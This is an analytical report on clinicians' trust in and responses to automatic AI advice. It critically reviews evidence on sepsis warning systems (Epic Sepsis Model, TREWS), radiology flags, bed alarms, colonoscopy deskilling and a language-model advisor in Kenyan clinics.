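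An AI system can also show its recommendation only when it disagrees with the user, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with pharmacists. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, non-clinicians decided on each face-matching task first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They followed the AI less often than people who received its advice in the usual way. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 84% of the time if they were right and switched 59% of the time if they were wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a similar protective effect in trainee teachers who made their own judgement first.

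Kostopoulou and colleagues' experiment on diagnosis by general practitioners also fits this pattern, since the early list of suggestions reliably improved accuracy and the late one did not. Doctors who get an automatic warning after they have decided are therefore probably less likely to be misled by it, but also less likely to use it when it is right.

### How simulated cases differ from a ward

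The researchers decide how often the advice is wrong, and they usually choose a high rate so that they can observe enough errors. Half of the advice was wrong in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, and the Pakistani trial planted errors in half of the cases. A language model in routine use should be wrong much less often, but clinicians might accept an even larger share of its mistakes. In the experiments that Schuler pooled, people checked alerts less as the alerts became more reliable.

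Many real alerts, by contrast, are wrong more than half the time. But a false sepsis alarm differs from a plausible wrong diagnosis written to deceive the reader, because a nurse may be able to dismiss the alarm with a glance at the patient. How often clinicians accept wrong advice also depends on which errors the researchers choose. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice did the most damage on X-rays where the abnormality was in a place readers often overlook, such as behind the heart.

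Most of these experiments attach advice to every case, so they cannot show whether clinicians become less careful when no warning appears. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment is a partial exception, because the AI left most findings unflagged and missed 18% of those that were present. Radiologists reported 7% of the unflagged findings if they saw the AI's output from the start and 8% if they gave their own answers before seeing it. This gives little sign that the missing flags made them less careful, but they knew they had to check all 33 findings on every X-ray, and a doctor on a ward has no such list.

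The participants also had few distractions. In the sepsis experiment, physicians typically took under two minutes per case, with no other patients waiting and no earlier alerts to handle. On a ward they might consider the same advice for only a few seconds. But a doctor with a real patient can also make checks that the participants could not. For example, the doctor can examine the patient's leg, order a test or come back in an hour. If there is time for them, those checks may catch wrong advice that looks convincing in a written case.

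## What clinicians say they want from automatic advice

Experiments with simulated cases show how clinicians respond to advice over a few minutes. Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask clinicians which patients they would trust the software with, what annoys them after years of use, and whom they expect to take the blame when something goes wrong.

For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care units and emergency departments. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Only 22 of the 57 had ever used AI in their clinical work, so most were predicting whether they would trust it.

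Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals could start with low-risk uses and extend AI to sicker patients as clinicians gain confidence, though they did not test this. If the AI warns of deterioration, a larger share of its alerts will be false among stable patients, who rarely deteriorate, as on the ordinary ward in the earlier table. Staff might then learn to ignore the system before it reaches the patients it suits best. This is less of a problem for advice on choosing an antibiotic, which 41 of the 57 clinicians said they wanted.

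Five prescribers, including physicians, also discussed a case of septic shock, and their answers suggested the opposite. They doubted that AI would help with routine steps such as giving the first fluids, but were more open to it for harder decisions later, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to settle the matter, and clinicians may still trust advice most on decisions where they need little help.

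### What "opt-in" meant

Darla and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians, including six nurses and three physicians, and showed them pairs of mock alerts. Ten of the 11 preferred "opt-in" alerts to "opt-out" alerts, though both kinds would have appeared without the clinician asking. The opt-in version recommended a different intravenous fluid and had buttons to accept or reject it. The opt-out version was a notice that the software had already ordered the other fluid, and the clinician had to cancel the order by hand.

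The ten clinicians wanted to approve a change before it happened. Darla and colleagues discuss this partly as a wish to control when advice appears, but the clinicians did not choose between automatic and requested advice.

Each pair of alerts also differed in several ways, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. For example, eight of the 11 preferred an alert that did not mention AI, but that version also presented the advice as clinical reasoning, which may be what they liked. Some did say they were tired of the term "AI". The preference for an alert that did not mention AI fits poorly with the survey, in which all 57 clinicians rated transparency as important or very important. Several of the researchers also work on the clinical trial that supplied the model for the mock alerts.

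### When most flags are false

Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely and had used software in their daily work that marks suspected bleeding in the brain. Only 12 (18%) thought false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 19 (29%) would recommend keeping the tool.

*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) had already measured the software's performance on 61,704 scans, 2.7% of which showed bleeding. The software flagged 76% of the scans with a bleed and left 92% of the others unflagged, but only 21% of its flags were correct.

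The false flags seem to have lowered the radiologists' opinion of the software in general. Only 32% agreed that it correctly identified most bleeds, although it had found three-quarters of them. More of them (43%) agreed that it rarely missed an important bleed, although it had missed a quarter of all bleeds. (Many of the missed ones may have been small.)

Radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on a scan that software had falsely flagged for a bleed, and 8 minutes 38 seconds on an unflagged scan without one. Over 14 months and 4,464 false flags, the extra minute adds up to about 77 hours, less than 1% of the time they spent on scans without a bleed. The flags may not have caused all of the extra time, because the calcium deposits and blurring that cause software errors can also slow radiologists down.

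Nobody measured how many bleeds the radiologists would have missed without the flags, so we can't tell whether 77 hours is too much. If one correct flag in a hundred revealed a bleed they would have missed, finding each of those bleeds would have taken about six and a half hours of extra reading. A third of the radiologists said the time spent on false flags outweighed the benefits. Specialists in brain imaging said so more often (12 of 23) than the others (10 of 42), perhaps because they expect to miss fewer bleeds without help.

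Half of the radiologists trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only 2 of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed. Advice can improve a diagnosis only by disagreeing with it, so the software would be useless to radiologists who never trusted it in those cases. The radiologists' distrust may still be justified if they are usually right, as the pharmacists in Kim and colleagues' experiment were.

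A radiologist can also benefit from a flag without believing it. Twenty-three of the 65 agreed the software made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. At least 21 of those 23 did not say they trusted it when it disagreed with them. They may just look at the scan again, which requires much less trust than changing the report.

Another hospital removed its software after a similar experience. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looked for blocked large arteries in emergency patients with a suspected stroke. In September 2021 it analysed scans of 48 patients and found both blockages, but two-thirds of its alerts were false. The manufacturer had reported that 95% to 98% of alerts were correct in groups of patients where about half had a blockage, compared with 4% at this hospital.

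Scaringi and colleagues attribute the radiologists' view that the program was inaccurate to a cognitive bias, because its sensitivity and specificity were as good as advertised. This is a little unfair, since the radiologists were right that most of the alerts were false. Dropping the program may still have been a mistake. A missed blockage can leave a patient severely disabled, so alerts could easily be worth checking even when only one in three is correct. However, two blockages are far too few to show that the program finds them reliably.

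### Three years with a bed alarm

Opinions can change with use, and not always in the same direction. *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System* (Götz, Eichenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of staff on a Swiss ward for older patients with delirium. A radar sensor there detects when a patient starts to get out of bed, and the system alerts the staff, who try to reach the patient before a fall. Fourteen staff members answered in 2021, 15 in 2022 and 23 in 2024, most of them nurses or nursing assistants. The table gives the estimated share of positive ratings for some of the 14 questions.

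| Aspect rated | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 95% | 78% | 92% |
| Benefit to patients | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| Reliability | 89% | 84% | 86% |
| Ease of use | 83% | 97% | 98% |
| Alerts on mobile devices | 55% | 62% | 88% |
| Missed bed exits | 95% | 56% | 80% |
| Feeling watched | 89% | 44% | 61% |
| Burden on staff | 81% | 24% | 53% |
| False alarms | 96% | 43% | 54% |

In 2024 the staff still found the alarm useful and good for patients, and easier to use than before, but they were much less positive about false alarms and their own burden. A single question about trust would not have shown this difference.

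The samples were small, and no individual rating changed by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of questions. The 2021 ratings were probably also too generous, because staff were then comparing the radar with a camera system that could not reliably detect patients leaving the ward's low beds. In 2022, staff had to put on protective equipment before answering some alarms because of the pandemic. Some of the staff also changed between surveys. The alarm itself probably didn't get worse, since the manufacturer's updates improved its accuracy during those years.

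A nurse who answers a bed alarm finds out almost immediately whether the patient was getting up, and the alarm does not contradict anyone's diagnosis. Staff therefore learn far more from three years of bed alarms than a family doctor would from three years of clot warnings. False clot warnings could easily irritate doctors too, but doctors are less certain to form a lasting good opinion of the warnings, because they seldom see so directly that one has helped.

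### Reasons, control and blame

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of what makes health workers trust AI advice. Health workers wanted to understand where a recommendation came from, to be properly trained and to see evidence that the tool worked in settings like theirs. They also valued their own experience with a tool and the endorsement of colleagues, as the clinicians interviewed about TREWS did. They worried about disrupted work, legal liability and losing control over decisions.

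The review is more useful for identifying clinicians' concerns than for ranking them. Sixteen of the 27 studies were purely qualitative, and the studies differed too much for Tun and colleagues to combine their results statistically. The tools ranged from a sepsis alarm to a calculator for blood transfusions, so the findings do not show what clinicians want specifically from advice they did not ask for. Giving clinicians what they ask for may not improve their decisions. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment relied on the sources they were shown, even when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

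Fear of legal blame could make clinicians accept advice they doubt. About a third of the teleradiologists (21 of 65) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software. Del Gaizo and colleagues did not ask whether the teleradiologists also felt vulnerable when they followed it.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, report on simulated consultations in which British diabetes and obstetrics clinicians saw actors playing patients, with different kinds of AI support. When the researchers asked who would be liable if a patient came to harm, several clinicians answered, "Me". They expected to be liable whether or not they had followed the AI. Lawton and colleagues agree that this is likely under current British law, and warn that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults in software they do not control. They also cite an Alan Turing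 Institute survey in which only 30% of clinicians were clear about who is responsible when a decision made with AI is wrong.

If a clinician rejects a recommendation and the patient is later harmed, the clinician may have to explain the rejection in court. Automatic advice makes this more likely, because a family doctor who never asked for advice may still have a dismissed clot warning on record. Some doctors might order a recommended test mainly to protect themselves, and the hospital would log this as acceptance. Others might be more afraid of following bad advice. None of these surveys shows which fear affects clinicians' behavior more.

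The clinicians in the simulated consultations generally preferred software that displayed relevant facts and risk figures without recommending anything. Lawton and colleagues advise health services to use only this kind of software until the law on faulty products covers AI properly. The clot warning, for example, could list the knee replacement and the fast pulse but leave out the suggested test. The doctor would then have no recommendation to reject, although the choice of facts would still make it fairly obvious that the software had flagged a possible clot.

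### What people say and what they do

What clinicians say about trust is weak evidence of how they will respond to an alert. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants gave wrong advice lower trust ratings but still accepted half of it. Most research on trust does not check for this mismatch. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 57 studies that measured trust in AI. Of these, 41 used participants' own reports, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 measured whether trust matched the AI's correctness.

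Clinicians may also find some of their own behaviour hard to notice or admit. Only 4 of the 65 teleradiologists said they looked less carefully at a scan when the software found no bleed. The true number could be higher, since careful reading is the core of their job.

People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Darla and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, flyers, meetings and word of mouth, so they could not calculate a response rate, and they suspect that clinicians interested in AI were more likely to take part. In the teleradiology survey, where one radiologist wrote "Please remove AI completely," the most annoyed may have been the most eager to respond, which would bias the results the other way.

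### Who should decide when advice appears?

Clinicians have good reasons to want a say in when advice appears. Unrequested advice interrupts their work, and Ancker and colleagues' data suggest that an unwanted alert can make them less attentive to a useful one. A clinician who asks for advice has time for it and a question in mind. Staff may also get rid of a tool they find burdensome.

A clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to ask for advice. The junior doctors in the Isabel trial rarely asked, and clinicians in Kenya underused a language model while they had to request its advice. The direct comparisons that Van de Velde and colleagues reviewed also favoured automatic advice.

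Clinicians' preferences are better evidence about the burden of automatic advice than about its benefits. Clinicians remember the false alarms that interrupted them and the times when they were unsure and wanted help. They are much less likely to remember a patient they confidently sent home with the wrong diagnosis, because they may never have learned of the mistake.

It makes sense to weigh those preferences heavily when deciding how advice appears, and less when deciding whether it appears. Little of what clinicians said in these studies rules out automatic advice. The clinicians at Emory objected to software that changed an order before they agreed, and the teleradiologists objected mainly to false flags. A clot warning could address both objections by leaving the doctor's orders alone and appearing only when the risk is high enough to justify an interruption. It would still have to appear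 when the doctor is sure the patient has a chest infection.

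## What happened when hospitals switched on automatic warnings

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, but the first signs are easy to attribute to another cause. Detecting sepsis is therefore an obvious use for software that monitors every patient's record, and American hospitals have used such software long enough to show how clinicians respond to it.

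Two warning systems have had very different receptions. Hundreds of hospitals have switched on the Epic Sepsis Model, which is supplied by Epic, a company whose record software many American hospitals use. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and ran it in five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington. Mirugwe presents the Epic model as one that staff learned to ignore and TREWS as one that saved lives. The published figures support part of this contrast, but some of it arises because the figures for the two systems count different things.

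### The Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculated it throughout the hospital stay. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute summarises the first large outside test of Epic's sepsis model, which Michigan Medicine researchers published in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would need to evaluate eight patients to find one case, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model's C-statistic was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

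A positive predictive value of 12% can be good enough for an alert that only prompts a look at the patient. A bigger problem was that the alerts added little. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives a figure of 7% for patients whom clinicians had missed. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. It raised alerts in about 6,900 hospitalisations, so staff would have had to evaluate about 38 patients to find one of those 183.

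Kamran and colleagues examined this problem more closely, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, a period that covers the entire first study. They measured the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the predictions it made late in a patient's stay. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that clinicians had begun to act.

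| Predictions counted | C-statistic | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations, so in the last row the alerts were about as accurate as picking patients at random. (The 87%, 63% and 53% quoted earlier from Mirugwe are C-statistics, not shares of patients identified.) Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. If the score rises because a doctor has ordered a blood culture, the alert reflects a suspicion the doctor already had.

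The last row may be a little harsh. A doctor can order a lactate test without seriously suspecting sepsis, and an alert an hour later might still speed up treatment. Epic's spokesperson also pointed out that other organisations had studied the model within different workflows and published good results for patients. But an alert that mostly follows doctors' own orders gives them a misleading impression of its usefulness. They may come to trust it because it matches their judgement day after day, even though it has never given them new information.

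The timing was no better in two public emergency departments in Houston, where the model produced interruptive alerts for physicians and nurses. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) analysed 145,885 visits from 2023 in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. In 550 (7.6%) of the 7,183 visits with an alert, sepsis began within the next six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. The published sensitivity for the six-hour window, 14.7%, is high because the calculation leaves out patients with sepsis whose alert came at some other time. Of all 5,433 patients with sepsis, about 10% had an alert within that window.

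### What a 13% acknowledgement rate means

Mirugwe reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* gives the same figure for Yale's health system, where the model issued more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 a day. AgileMD promotes a competing warning system, eCART, and says Yale's nurses responded to it in over 90% of cases.

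Staff probably ignored a great many alerts, but the percentage depends on how the alerts are counted. The acknowledgement rate is 14% if a nurse acknowledges one of seven alerts about the same patient, even though someone has considered that patient. It is also 14% if seven nurses get one alert each and six ignore it. The rate also doesn't measure whether the ignored alerts were wrong, though most of them probably were, given the accuracy of the model's first version elsewhere.

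Michigan is a clearer case of staff rejecting the alerts. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. The pandemic may have made the model less accurate by changing the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff. A nurse with twice the usual number of very sick patients may have no time to respond to them.

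### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Unlike the first, it can be adapted to each hospital using that hospital's past records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained to predict sepsis under the formal Sepsis-3 definition.

The updated sepsis model is clearly better than the old version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems while the old version ran silently alongside. The new version's C-statistic was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

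The new model was also much better at predicting sepsis before clinicians recognised it. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the model's C-statistic fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Its correct warnings typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising the sepsis.

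Staff may not notice as much improvement as these figures suggest. If every score above the cut-off counts as an alert, a hospital has to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Counted over the whole hospital stay, the number falls to between 4 and 8. Muting repeats for eight hours after each alert reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

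The test also has a weakness common to most studies of live warnings. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that leads a doctor to do both is more likely to be counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version, and those may have raised the earlier rate in the same way.

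The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, which excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis at Michigan. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. A doctor who changes jobs could therefore get much better or worse warnings from a model with almost the same name.

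### How clinicians responded to TREWS

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2022) followed TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system, from April 2018 to March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised alerts in 31,591 of them, or 6.7%. It flagged 82% of the patients whom the researchers later identified as having had sepsis.

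When TREWS raised an alert, a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, could open a page and record whether the patient had sepsis. Clinicians did this for 53% of alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated.

The 89% is impressive, since Henry and colleagues put the usual response to such systems at 6% to 45% of alerts. It can't be compared directly with the 13% from Yale, because it is a share of patients who had an alert, while Yale's figure is a share of all the times an alert fired. A clinician who opened the page and dismissed the alert as nonsense would also count towards the 89%, so it measures attention more than trust.

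Henry and colleagues also published enough figures to fill in, approximately, the table of four outcomes that hospital logs usually leave blank.

| Patient's status by later criteria | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Total evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 (71%) | about 2,200 | about 7,600 |
| No sepsis | about 5,250 (25%) | about 15,400 | about 20,650 |

Clinicians were almost three times as likely to confirm an alert for a patient with sepsis as for one without, so they were not clicking at random. Their evaluations matched the later criteria about 74% of the time. Dismissing every alert would have matched 73% of the time, but would have missed all 7,600 sepsis cases.

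About half of the confirmed alerts in the table were for patients who did not meet the later criteria. Henry and colleagues give the system's precision as one in three, which is the share of alerts that clinicians confirmed. By the later criteria, about one alert in four was correct (8,033 of 31,591). That is still about twice the 12% in the first Michigan study, even though sepsis was less common at the Johns Hopkins hospitals. However, the two studies defined sepsis differently.

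The 5,250 confirmations can't all be counted as over-reliance, because some of these patients may have had a serious infection that early antibiotics stopped before it damaged an organ. Some of the 2,200 unconfirmed alerts may also have come before the patient had sepsis, in which case the clinician answered the on-screen question correctly. Even with two years of records, the four outcomes are less certain than in an experiment where researchers wrote the cases.

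### Faster treatment and fewer deaths

Among patients with sepsis, those whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alert was dismissed or left unevaluated. Doctors who confirm an alert think the patient has sepsis, while those who dismiss one usually don't, so the doctors who confirm would probably order antibiotics sooner even if the alert had no influence on them. Prompt evaluation, whatever the clinician decided, was associated with a smaller difference of 1.12 hours.

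*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than the rest, a difference of 3.3 percentage points.

Mirugwe calls this a trial, but nobody assigned patients at random to quick or slow responses. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that the researchers describe the result only as an association. It gives the example of an overwhelmed care team, which may take hours to answer an alert and whose patients may do worse for many other reasons.

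Henry and colleagues' data suggest further differences. When a patient did have sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert if the usual symptoms were absent, if the patient was already very ill in other ways, or if it was evening or night. Such patients may well be more likely to die however quickly anyone answers the alert. But clinicians answered more promptly for patients over 70, who are at greater risk of dying, so the comparison could also understate the benefit.

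An example with invented numbers shows how much such differences could matter. Suppose that 10% of patients with obvious sepsis and 25% of those with puzzling sepsis die, and that answering the alert changes neither rate. If 70% of the promptly confirmed cases are obvious but only 50% of the others are, the death rates will be 14.5% and 17.5%. The promptly confirmed group then appears 17% less likely to die, which is close to what Adams and colleagues found. Their adjustment would remove this difference if the record showed which cases were puzzling, but not if only the doctor at the bedside could tell.

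One can also ask whether earlier antibiotics would be enough to explain the result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour of delay in treatment. At that rate, 1.85 hours would account for a reduction of about 7%, less than half of the 18.7%. The alerts may have improved other parts of care too, such as monitoring. Or much of the rest may come from differences between the patients. (The 4% itself comes from studies that could have the same problem.)

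Adams and colleagues compared only patients who had alerts. Even with perfect adjustment, that comparison would not show how all of a hospital's patients would do with and without the system, including those it never flags and those it flags wrongly. A hospital needs to know this when deciding whether to switch on a warning, and randomised trials can test it directly.

Some caution is also warranted because the university and two of the researchers have a declared financial interest under a licence agreement with Bayesian Health, a company linked to TREWS.

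### How trust formed at one hospital

The interviews in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, with 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the TREWS hospitals, help explain the high response. When the interviews began, the system had been running for 11 months in the emergency department and 6 months on the other wards.

TREWS had replaced a poor rule-based sepsis alert. One physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting staff to reorder a lactate test whenever they opened the patient's chart, even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. All 20 clinicians preferred the new system. Some of their trust may therefore have been relief that the old alert was gone. The same may be true of the Swiss nurses whose bed alarm replaced an unreliable camera.

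Hardly any of the clinicians understood how the model worked. Most could not say how it differed from the old rules, and some wrongly believed that it also checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. This did not seem to matter much to them, and they said they had learned how the system behaved by watching it with different kinds of patients. The page marked the measurements that had most influenced a score, but clinicians had little time to study such details.

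Endorsements from colleagues and department heads also helped, as did outside evidence. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the system had been tested on patients similar to "the patients that I'm treating". Developers attended staff meetings, and clinicians could ask about design choices and request changes. Few hospitals that buy a finished product can expect that much attention.

Clinicians could also disagree with an alert without much trouble, because they could confirm it, dismiss it or pause it until they knew more. Physicians said an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but they insisted that it did not sway them and that they followed their own judgement when they disagreed. They may have been wrong about this, since people don't always know what has swayed them.

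At the clinicians' request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before it raised an alert. A doctor could then check the patient at the bedside. This probably increased trust a lot, because an early warning about a patient who looks well seems false even when it is right. But the delay also lost some of the time an early warning is supposed to gain. If a warning comes only once doctors can easily verify it, they will often already suspect the problem. In the experiment described earlier, clinicians would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before patients met the formal definition of sepsis.

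When asked what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient did have sepsis. Learning the second way puts patients at risk. A hospital could give clinicians much of the same experience by telling them afterwards which of the alerts they dismissed had been correct.

The researchers chose people who had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk, so anyone who had quietly stopped looking at it was unlikely to take part. The interviews took place only once, when the system had been running for six to 11 months, so they don't show how long clinicians took to trust it, which for some may have been only a week.

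### Polyp detection and loss of skill

Several of the TREWS clinicians worried that colleagues would come to depend on the software and lose their ability to assess patients. One claimed to have seen people "stop assessing" once they got instructions from a tool. The best-known evidence for this fear comes from a different kind of automatic advice.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor does not ask for the box, but can check it immediately by looking more closely. A doctor may see several boxes in one examination, and so gains experience with them much faster than with a clot warning that appears once a week.

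*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. In the later period, doctors used AI for some examinations but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

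That is six fewer patients per hundred with a detected adenoma (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). If the cause was loss of skill, the effect is serious after only three months. Doctors used to waiting for a box may search less actively when no box can appear. This would be Meyer's reliance continuing in examinations where the absence of a box gives no information.

But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Counting those done with AI, the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture, and the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI.

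In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the software. The difference is small enough to be chance. But if it is real, something lowered detection even with the software's help, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain that more plausibly than dependence on the software.

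Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have been as good as ever at recognising polyps but paid less attention on days without the software, perhaps because those examinations had come to feel like the exception. Attention might return within days of switching the software off for good, while a lost skill could take months of practice to rebuild. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to show which had happened. It is a good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but weak evidence about how much worse they become.

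Sepsis alerts might have less of this effect, because they are occasional and doctors still assess all the patients who don't trigger one. Or the effect might be harder to see, because no hospital routinely measures how well its doctors recognise sepsis with the warnings turned off, whereas a centre can count adenomas in every examination.

### Separating experience from willingness

Henry and colleagues found that clinicians who had recently interacted with TREWS were 22% more likely to evaluate the next alert within three hours. They were also less likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who did have sepsis. Using the system may have taught them to trust it, but these findings don't establish that.

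However, the clinicians with recent interactions had already chosen to respond at least once. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of clinicians consistently answer 90% of their alerts promptly and the other half consistently answer 60%. Among those who answered their last alert, 78% will answer the next one, compared with 66% of those who did not. The first group is 18% more likely to respond even though no one has learned anything, and that is nearly the difference Henry and colleagues found.

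Henry and colleagues discuss both explanations, calling a person's general willingness to accept such tools "dispositional trust" and the trust that comes from using one "learned trust". They add a third, "situational trust", which depends on the setting. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely to respond promptly, perhaps because they saw more alerts, or because they spent more time at the computer or knew less about each patient. But more exposure did not always help, as clinicians were less likely to evaluate a new alert after 24 hours with many alerts.

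Most clinicians also probably saw too few alerts to learn the system's accuracy for themselves. In two years, 1,965 clinicians evaluated alerts for 28,243 patients, an average of about 14 each. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 20 alerts with prompt feedback to distinguish a tool that is right half the time from one that is right 80% of the time. Some emergency physicians must have seen far more than 14, but many other clinicians saw only a handful. Colleagues, training and the presence of the development team probably accounted for much of their willingness to respond.

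The TREWS records show that a large group of clinicians can keep answering automatic warnings for two years, even when about three in four are false by later criteria. They don't show how many weeks or alerts it took to reach that point. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same clinicians from their first alert, including those who never respond, and have reviewers judge which alerts were right. They could then see whether a clinician's tenth or fiftieth decision was better than the first. If wards also received the system at different times, in random order, researchers could separate the effects of growing experience from those of a new software version, a busy winter or a change in staff.

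## One tool, first on request and then automatic: clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, has come closer to such a study than any of the sepsis projects. In February 2024 it added a language model called AI Consult to its patient records, and clinicians had to press a button to get its advice. In January 2025 it introduced a second version, which checks every visit and shows warnings unprompted. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, received these warnings, while the software ran for the other half without showing them.

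Most of the users were clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and a year of supervised practice. They treat patients of all ages and with any complaint, often without a senior colleague to ask. Good advice could therefore help them more than it would help most physicians, but they may find bad advice harder to recognise.

They already had some experience with computer prompts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda introduced rule-based reminders in 2019–2020. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was also working to improve quality in other ways. The rules covered only some common conditions, whereas a language model could comment on anything in the notes.

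### A year with a button

In version 1, a clinician pressed the button and chose a type of answer. The choices were a full consultation of several paragraphs, a summary of one paragraph at most, a management plan and, from September 2024, a rating of the clinician's own notes. The record system then sent the notes, without the patient's identity, to an OpenAI model and displayed its reply. Busy clinicians mostly chose the summary, which made up 61% of queries.

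*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analysed 258,106 visits between February and October 2024. The share in which clinicians used AI Consult rose from 4% to 47% over that period. Penda's only change to the tool in that time was to add an option to rate notes, so better software can't explain the rise. Training, encouragement from colleagues and growing familiarity with the tool could all have contributed.

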